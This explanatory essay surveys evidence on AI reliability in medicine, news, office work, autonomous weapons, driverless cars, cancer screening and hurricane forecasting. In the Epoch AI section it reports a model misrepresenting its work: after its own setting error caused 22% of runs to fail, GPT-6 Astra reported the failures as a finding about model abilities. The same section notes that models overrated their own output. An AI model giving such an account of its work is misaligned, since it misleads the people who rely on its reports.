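A model can answer medical questions well and still not help the people who ask them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., University of Oxford, 2026) describes a study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

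When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Transcripts show this was partly because users often left out important symptoms. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often failed to include it in their final answer.

The models themselves performed less well than the 94.9% suggests. They chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in less than 44.2%. This choice usually matters more to a patient than the name of the disease, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor. Most of the failures on this measure occurred even without users involved, and better communication could have closed a gap of only about 12 points.

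All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Only another test with people can show whether the gap has closed. Higher scores on medical exam questions would not be enough, since the Oxford models also scored well when tested without users. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and a person who is really in pain may describe it more fully.

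The results can be better when the user is a clinician. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had a tool that ran GPT-4o in the background of the medical record and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. GPT-4o was also one of the three models in the Oxford study, but in Nairobi clinicians wrote the notes it checked and decided what to do with its warnings.

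The 16% is a relative reduction, so clinicians with the tool still made 84 diagnostic errors for every 100 that the others made. The study found no significant difference in how patients fared, possibly because many errors in primary care do no lasting harm, as minor illnesses get better anyway. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a good result. Even so, the study is more useful to a hospital than an exam score, because it compares clinicians with and without AI on real patients.

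### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, which is the most widely quoted figure on the subject. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025 and assessed about 3,000 answers.

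Many of these answers were factually correct. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, while major problems with accuracy affected 20%. Results also varied widely between products. Gemini had significant problems, mainly poor sourcing, in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other product tested.

Even the 20% includes errors that vary widely in seriousness. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death, which would embarrass a reader who repeated it but would rarely do more harm. An outdated answer about a change in the law could cost someone money. The journalists did not assess human reporters' articles in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether people would be better informed by reading the news instead. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for readers, although that doesn't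 make their findings wrong. The figures describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025, and all of them have changed models since.

### Whole pieces of work

In most of these tests, models answer questions, but employers need finished work. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague.

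In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye consider that a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. They also doubt that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones.

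In November Epoch tested six newer models, and again none met its standard on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer could not have told from their benchmark scores which did this work better. The one partial success was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not of an employee.

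A model can score 82% and still produce no acceptable work, because acceptable work has to meet every requirement at once. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 82% it will succeed about once in seven, and it needs 98% on each requirement to succeed four times out of five. Real requirements are not independent or equally important, but the pattern is general. A model can improve a great deal on each requirement while most of its work still needs fixing, and further improvement then quickly increases the share of work that doesn't.

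Earlier tests show the same pattern. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how AI agents fail, most of them about models that are now old. In one test from 2024, GPT-4 had to plan trips under many constraints at once, such as budgets and dates. Only 0.6% of its plans met every constraint, though it met individual constraints far more often. Later researchers reached about 65% by combining stronger models with separate software that checked the plans.

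Some of the failures Epoch saw were more serious than a missed requirement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect it. By contrast, when Fable 5.1 produced a graphic with too much information, anyone could see the problem. Both count as failures on a task, but the first could have led Epoch to publish something false.

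In November, most of the models' weaknesses in research were again in their judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so it is risky to let a model decide when its own work is good enough.

None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always show AI failing at the rest. Epoch also held the models to the standard it expects of finished work, which its employees presumably don't meet in some first drafts. The results are good evidence that Epoch can't hand these tasks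 over to AI, but weaker evidence of how much of an ordinary office's work AI could do.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work and compares AI directly with people. Human evaluators judge whether AI's work on freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began. By mid-2026 the share had reached 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain may come from the software around the models, which the testers also improved.

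So even Fable 5 fell short of the professional on 84% of projects. Like the number of cases in Charlotin's database, this figure is not an error rate, because it includes both animations that do not play and competent ones that a client would like slightly less than the professional's. It is also weak evidence of how often the same model gets facts wrong, since a model could be right about almost everything it states and still be unable to draw a usable floor plan.

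Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, thinks this is increasingly typical. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. This is one user's impression, though it fits what Epoch found. If he is right, checking AI's work will require more skill than it used to. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, but only someone who could have run an experiment would notice that its main finding came from a badly chosen setting.

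## The view that AI should stay out of high-stakes decisions until its reliability is shown

In industries where faulty equipment can kill people, makers usually have to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it. Some people want the same rule for AI in medicine, law, finance and defence. They can point to the errors that researchers and judges have found, but their main argument is about uncertainty. Whatever a given AI system scores on tests today, nobody can say with much confidence how often it will fail in real use, and supporters of the rule think patients and defendants shouldn't be put at risk to find out.

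Many Americans seem to hold a looser version of this view. In March 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,500 adults (CBS News, 2026). Respondents were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or handling their finances. Those who did not want AI handling their money were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it to analyse data. Some of these people might refuse AI however well it performed, so their discomfort doesn't necessarily mean they are waiting for proof that it is reliable. Safety engineers have a more useful version of the view, because they state a condition that AI could meet.

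### What safety engineers ask for

How reliable a system must be shown to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Aviation authorities class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require the worst to be the rarest. The target of one failure per billion flight hours applies only to catastrophic failures. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four "safety integrity levels". At the highest level, a protective system that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the times it is needed. Few engineers would hold an AI that reads scans to the aviation target, since a misread scan harms one patient and a failed flight control can kill hundreds.

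Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University want similar thresholds to govern the release of AI agents. An organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety, and keep any agent that fell short in a closed test environment. The minimum would rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person approves its work first, but it would be unacceptable if its actions took effect directly. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit. Otherwise an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a good average.

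Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that, in engineering terms, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence that holds under those conditions. A vendor's bare statement that its model is 95% accurate doesn't meet that standard. The standard is easier to meet than it looks in one respect, because Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that it has no sound basis for an answer and refers the case to a person. An AI that read 6,000 of a hospital's 10,000 scans dependably and referred the other 4,000 could therefore pass, even if it would have misread many of the scans it referred.

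### How much testing it takes

Showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. Suppose an AI fails on a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent. The chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

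This is why the hospital needed 300 correct readings in a row to show an error rate below 1%. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

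| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 100 scans | 300 scans |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the minimum for the highest industrial level | 30,000 demands |
| No more deaths per mile than US drivers | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. A thousand aircraft that never landed would need more than three centuries to log the flight hours.

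These numbers also assume that the AI makes no errors during the test. If it makes one, the hospital needs about 475 scans instead of 300. A system that is good enough will often fail the test by bad luck. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 scans without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need an error rate almost 30 times lower than the permitted rate. A longer test that allows a few errors would pass more of the good systems, but it costs more, and someone has to establish the right answer for every extra case.

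A recent experiment on telecom networks illustrates how little a short clean record can show. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to set up or change services on an emulated network and checked whether this broke services already running there. The researchers want the chance of such damage to be about one in 100,000 and say that no current system is near that. The agents did no damage, but by the rule of three, the 88 tabulated runs can only show that the damage rate is below about 3.4%, or 3,400 times the target. Even that figure combines different tasks and tools. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs.

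The agents in the experiment did no damage partly because the network kept each customer's services separate, so a mistake in one could not spread to the others. Where engineers can limit the damage from a failure, they don't need to prove that the AI almost never fails. This works best when most of the harm would be collateral, and helps less with a diagnosis or a prison sentence, where the wrong answer harms the person directly.

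### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers knew about the limits of testing long before chatbots. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing life-critical software to the standard it needs would take an impractical amount of time. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year and gave a rule of thumb. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

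Aircraft still rely on software because aviation authorities consider how engineers specified, designed and reviewed it, as well as test results. Supporters of earlier deployment can argue that AI deserves the same treatment. Testers of a medical AI already have results from earlier versions and similar tasks, and good prior evidence reduces the number of new cases they need.

This reply has some force, but prior evidence is worth less for AI than for flight software, because nobody can read a neural network line by line as engineers can read flight software. Older "expert systems" followed explicit rules that a person could inspect. As Pan and colleagues explain, the reasoning that a current model writes out may be unsound or may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is right. And because AI's abilities are uneven, a system's long record on chest X-rays shows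 less about how well it reads brain scans than a doctor might assume.

### Evidence that goes out of date

The rule of three applies to future cases only if they resemble the test cases. Rabanser and colleagues point out that testers have no fixed set of tasks to sample from for AI agents, because agents may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. It can also be unclear what counts as a failure, as when an agent gets the right result by an unsafe route. Without a fixed set of tasks or a stable definition of failure, a tester can't calculate a meaningful failure rate, however many cases there are.

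The system also changes, because model providers often release updates, and each can alter reliability in ways that accuracy scores don't show. A small change to the standing instructions can also affect what an agent does. Pan and colleagues want organisations to retest the affected parts whenever the model, instructions, tools or workflow change, because the old evidence may no longer apply. They give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. No part has obviously broken, and a test run before the procedure changed would not have revealed the problem.

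Frequent updates limit how much reliability a single user can demonstrate. If the hospital's AI changes every six months, the hospital gets 5,000 scans from each version. Even if the AI reads every scan correctly, the hospital can only establish that the error rate is below about one in 1,700 before it has to start again. To establish a rate below one in 10,000 on its own, the hospital would have to refuse updates or show that they did not change the relevant behaviour.

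A common reply is that monitoring AI in use can supply the missing evidence. A hundred such hospitals would have 500,000 scans from each version, enough to show an error rate below one in 160,000. But the hospitals would have to record how many scans the AI read as well as how many it got wrong, and check the readings that looked fine. Pan and colleagues note that records of AI failures rarely include how much people used the system, a gap that also makes lists of fake citations hard to interpret.

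Pan and colleagues also suggest treating each new version as a repair and tracking whether failures become rarer, which engineers call reliability growth. This lets later versions benefit from what users learned about earlier ones, but Butler and Finelli found that such methods still required too much testing to show the reliability levels life-critical systems need. Monitoring could plausibly show that a medical AI errs on fewer than one scan in 10,000, but it would not come close to showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

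Staged release is a way to collect this evidence with less risk. The hospital could first have the AI read scans without showing its results to the radiologists, who would make every decision, then let it handle one simple kind of scan, and then add others. People who want proof first have little reason to object to the first stage, since it doesn't affect patients. The later stages are harder to accept, because patients then bear some of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini's rule is also a reason to expand slowly. If the AI has read 10,000 scans without an error, the rule gives only even odds that it will read another 10,000 without one, and the record is very weak evidence that it will read a million without one.

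### One model, one mistake

Even if an AI and a doctor make errors at the same rate, the AI's errors may be harder to catch. If two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours independently, there is a 1% chance that both will miss a patient's tumour. If two hospitals use the same AI, which also misses 10%, a second opinion may add nothing, and the chance stays close to 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers cannot work out the chance of a joint failure by multiplying the agents' failure rates.

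Buying a second AI from another company may help less than it seems to. AI models often share training data, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that the models' failures are correlated. Butler and Finelli raised a similar concern about conventional software. Engineers hoped to reach very high reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program, but nobody could show by experiment that the versions' failures would be independent often enough to meet the targets for life-critical systems.

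A flaw in an AI model is more serious when many institutions use the same model. If 1,000 hospitals each used one model to read 10,000 scans a year, a flaw that affected one scan in 1,000 would cause 10,000 misreadings a year. A radiologist with the same blind spot, reading one hospital's scans, would cause ten. A thousand radiologists with different blind spots of the same size would also cause 10,000 misreadings, but the model's errors would fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient. In finance, many firms using one model might all sell at the same moment, which could do more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes.

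However, ten thousand identical errors are easier to recognise than ten thousand different ones, and a single update can correct them everywhere, whereas retraining 1,000 radiologists would take much longer. Whether a shared model is more dangerous overall depends largely on how quickly someone notices the flaw. This is a good reason for hospitals to pool their records, and to be wary of adopting one model everywhere before they do.

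### Could human professionals pass?

Critics of this view say that few professionals could pass the tests its supporters set for AI. Hospitals don't require new radiologists to read 30,000 scans without a mistake. Courts let lawyers practise, though the lawyers Vals AI tested on legal research lost almost a third of the marks.

One reason to test AI more heavily than people is that an examiner can learn less from a short exam about an AI than about a trainee. Another is that an AI's blind spot affects more patients. These reasons justify a longer and more varied test, but not a lower permitted error rate. If good radiologists err on 2% of a certain kind of scan, a hospital has little reason to require an AI to err on no more than one in 10,000, and doing so could keep out a system that would save lives.

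So the objection works against a demand for near-perfection, but not against the more modest demand that AI be shown to be about as reliable as the people it would replace. Testing for this is often feasible. Showing an error rate below 2% takes 150 error-free readings for each kind of scan, or a few hundred if the AI makes some errors. The aviation target is much harder to test because people expect aircraft systems to fail far less often than any human does.

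### Autonomous weapons

The case for waiting is probably strongest for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. A wrong decision can kill people, and nobody can reverse it. Silent trials and simulations can supply some evidence of reliability, but an enemy will look for conditions that the tests left out. A trick that fools one weapon could also fool every other weapon that runs on the same model.

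In early 2026 Anthropic made this case about its own AI models. The US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, asked in January for "unrestricted use" of the models for all lawful purposes, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, an objection that greater accuracy would not remove. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

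Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Department to make the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

Amodei's judgement is more credible because a company rarely gains by calling its own product unreliable. Anthropic later gave a court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Amodei's statement includes no error rates and no threshold for acceptable reliability. Without a threshold, a temporary objection can become permanent, or end whenever the company changes its mind. A safety engineer would want a maximum rate for each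 kind of failure, such as attacks on civilians, and the conditions in which the weapon had to meet it.

The next day, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts.

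The government's public case was mostly about who decides. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said control of the military rests with the president and the Department, "not a tech company", Fox News reported. Someone could accept that and still think Amodei was right about the models. The military also said people made the final decisions when it used AI in the Iran conflict, so it was not defending a fully autonomous system already in use there.

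The government had its own reliability argument, which was about the supplier. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the Department considered necessary and authorised by contract. A commander can't depend on a tool, however accurate, that its maker might restrict during an operation. Amodei had said that Anthropic never tried to limit use of its technology case by case, and he promised a smooth handover if the Department changed suppliers.

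Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) issued an order in March restoring the situation that existed before the government acted. In August she ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". But the appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation during a military conflict. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, holding that balancing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job.

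The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

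A win for Anthropic would not keep AI out of autonomous weapons. The lawsuits concern whether the government could blacklist the company, so the judges don't need to decide how reliable its models are. Lin's March order left the Department free to switch to other AI providers, and Amodei says the Department will contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". One supplier's refusal may delay the use of AI in such weapons, but a requirement to prove reliability first would have to bind the Department itself.

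## The view that AI should be used wherever it beats the alternative

A hospital that keeps AI out until it is proven reliable still exposes its patients to doctors' errors. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, yet the programme caught only 70% to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. On the comparative view, the hospital should ask whether its patients would be better off with the AI, counting those harmed while it waits. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He objected that people expect the cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" how many people human drivers kill.

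### Comparing expected harm

An AI system can make fewer errors than the alternative and still do more harm. The comparative view therefore needs a comparison of expected harm, which for each option is:

expected harm per case = (error rate × average severity of an error) + cost of checking

The error rate here covers only the errors that remain after any checking. Suppose the hospital's doctors err on 12% of its 10,000 scans a year and the AI on 10%. The AI then makes 1,000 errors instead of 1,200, and if all errors were equally bad, the hospital should use it. But if 30% of the AI's errors are severe, compared with 20% of the doctors', the AI makes 300 severe errors a year and the doctors make 240.

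| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Severe errors | 240 | 300 |
| Mild errors | 960 | 700 |
| Total harm if a severe error is 3 times as bad as a mild one | 1,680 | 1,600 |
| Total harm if a severe error is 10 times as bad | 3,360 | 3,700 |

The doctors are the better choice if a severe error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a mild one. A missed tumour is surely that much worse than an unnecessary repeat scan, so this hospital should keep its doctors even though the AI is more accurate.

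Having a radiologist check the AI's results can make it less harmful than the doctors again. If a quick look caught a quarter of the AI's errors of each kind, the AI's total harm in the last row would fall to 2,775, which is 585 less than the doctors'. But the radiologist could have spent that time on other patients, so this arrangement is better than relying on the doctors only if the lost time does less harm than about 58 severe errors would.

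### The cost of delay

The argument that waiting leads to more deaths owes much to Nidhi Kalra, who had also helped to work out how much testing driverless cars would need. *The Enemy of Good*, by Kalra and David Groves (2017), modelled US road deaths under different policies. One allowed driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others held them back until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not save lives in any scenario they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths. In the short run, the permissive policy saved more lives in "nearly all conditions" (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*).

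A 10% safety improvement alone can't account for the largest of these numbers, half a million lives saved. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 US road deaths in a year. If driverless cars did all the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 3,500 lives a year, or 176,000 over half a century. To save half a million in that time, they would have to keep getting safer after their release.

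It would also be hard to know that a car was 10% safer. By the usual statistical standard, a fleet that really was 10% safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it from deaths alone. In practice, the policy would have to rely on data from less severe crashes, simulation and judgement.

Early release can also backfire. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A car that is only 10% safer will still have 90% as many crashes, and any of them could set the technology back by years. A car that is 80% safer carries much less risk of this.

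The length of the wait matters too. If the hospital's AI would prevent 200 errors a year of average severity, 100 preventable errors would occur during a six-month silent trial. That delay is reasonable if there is a fair chance that the AI is worse than the doctors, but not if earlier trials have already shown that it isn't.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has the strongest evidence that an AI system beats people at a dangerous task. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

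Comparisons like this can mislead if the AI works in easier conditions than people do. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared 127 million miles of its cars' driving, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same hours. Human crash rates between midnight and 4am were two to six times the average. Waymo also does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, so the older method, which ignored the hour, was if anything unfair to Waymo. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every time slot, and 359 fewer in total. For serious injuries, the difference was statistically significant only in some of the late-night slots.

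An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Its crash rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any type.

Waymo produced all of those figures, so the independent IIHS study is valuable even though it is smaller. Companies must report very minor bumps to the federal government, while people often don't report even serious crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They counted the doubtful cases as crashes. On this basis, Waymo had 64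 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. People driving in the same cities would have had about 203, so Waymo's total was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

Some of the data are too sparse to support firm conclusions. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes. There were only three crashes with cyclists, and the confidence interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to 269% more. Waymo's more recent data show 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes. Even 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths, because human drivers at the national rate would have caused only about three over that distance.

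All of this evidence comes from one company's cars on city streets without snow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen. Other companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers only "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

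### Cancer screening

Researchers can test AI more rigorously in medicine than in road safety, because they can randomly assign patients to AI or usual care. The largest such test in breast screening is MASAI, a trial of 105,915 women in Sweden's national programme. Two radiologists read each scan in the control group. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and assisted the radiologists as they read.

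*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms did not rise significantly, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women that had narrowly missed statistical significance, so even a trial of that size could barely detect the difference.

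Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, that difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's aim on this measure was to show that AI was no worse. The same expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

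MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists, so it doesn't show that AI can replace them. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI and radiologists read the same scans, came closer to testing whether it can. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 93% to 104%. A hospital could reasonably conclude that AI alone is about as good as two radiologists at finding cancers, but not that it would bring the 29% improvement seen in MASAI.

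### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in late June 2025. Google DeepMind's model is the most accurate at predicting where storms will go. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle.

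The model also beats the Center's own forecasters. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones through 6 September. The forecasters could see the model's output, so on this measure their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

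Yet the Center still has people write the official forecast, partly because it wants more than the smallest average error. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't keep reversing an evacuation order. Forecasters accept slightly larger errors to get a steadier forecast, so that each error does less harm on average. With Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A 30% difference in error is a lot to give up, and nobody seems to have measured whether the steadier forecast is worth it.

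The model's advantage also depends on the task. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength. Europe's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting storm tracks in 2025, but it was worse than simple historical averages at predicting strength. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, adds that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. He thinks specialists matter "more than ever", partly because they decide which models to trust for a given storm.

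### From narrow systems to chatbots

Each of these systems does one kind of job repeatedly, unlike a general chatbot, and people find out fairly soon whether it went wrong. For example, a five-day forecast can be checked after five days. Police records, screening programmes and past storm tracks also show how well people did before AI, so researchers can compare the results.

Chatbots seldom offer either advantage. People ask them about anything, and usually nobody records how often the answers are wrong or what the users would have done otherwise. Even within medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI picks out findings in images, and treats open-ended diagnosis separately. The Nairobi study of GPT-4o shows that researchers can make a similar comparison for a general model if they build the model into one workflow.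 The comparative view therefore supports particular systems in particular uses, and Waymo's record is not a reason to trust a chatbot with a prescription.

### Better than whom?

An AI system can be better than one alternative and worse than another. The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people actually drive and how well a person could drive, and consider both worth studying.

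Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. A study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, but the study can't show how much of it comes from bad drivers.

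Policymakers should compare an AI with whatever it would actually replace. A robotaxi at 2am may replace a drunk driver, a sober taxi driver or a train. If it replaces the train, it adds a car to the road and probably adds risk. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so its fleet should still prevent injuries overall if more than 18 of every 100 miles it drives, including empty miles, replace miles a person would have driven.

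Whether AI beats radiologists depends on which radiologists it is compared with, and in what setting. One AI system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on test sets of mammograms, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging. A hospital whose radiologists are among the other 39% would lose accuracy by switching to it. In a review of 16 studies, AI did better than radiologists reading scans for an experiment, but only about as well as radiologists had originally done in real screening programmes. A vendor that quotes only the experiments is therefore comparing AI with a lower standard than real screening.

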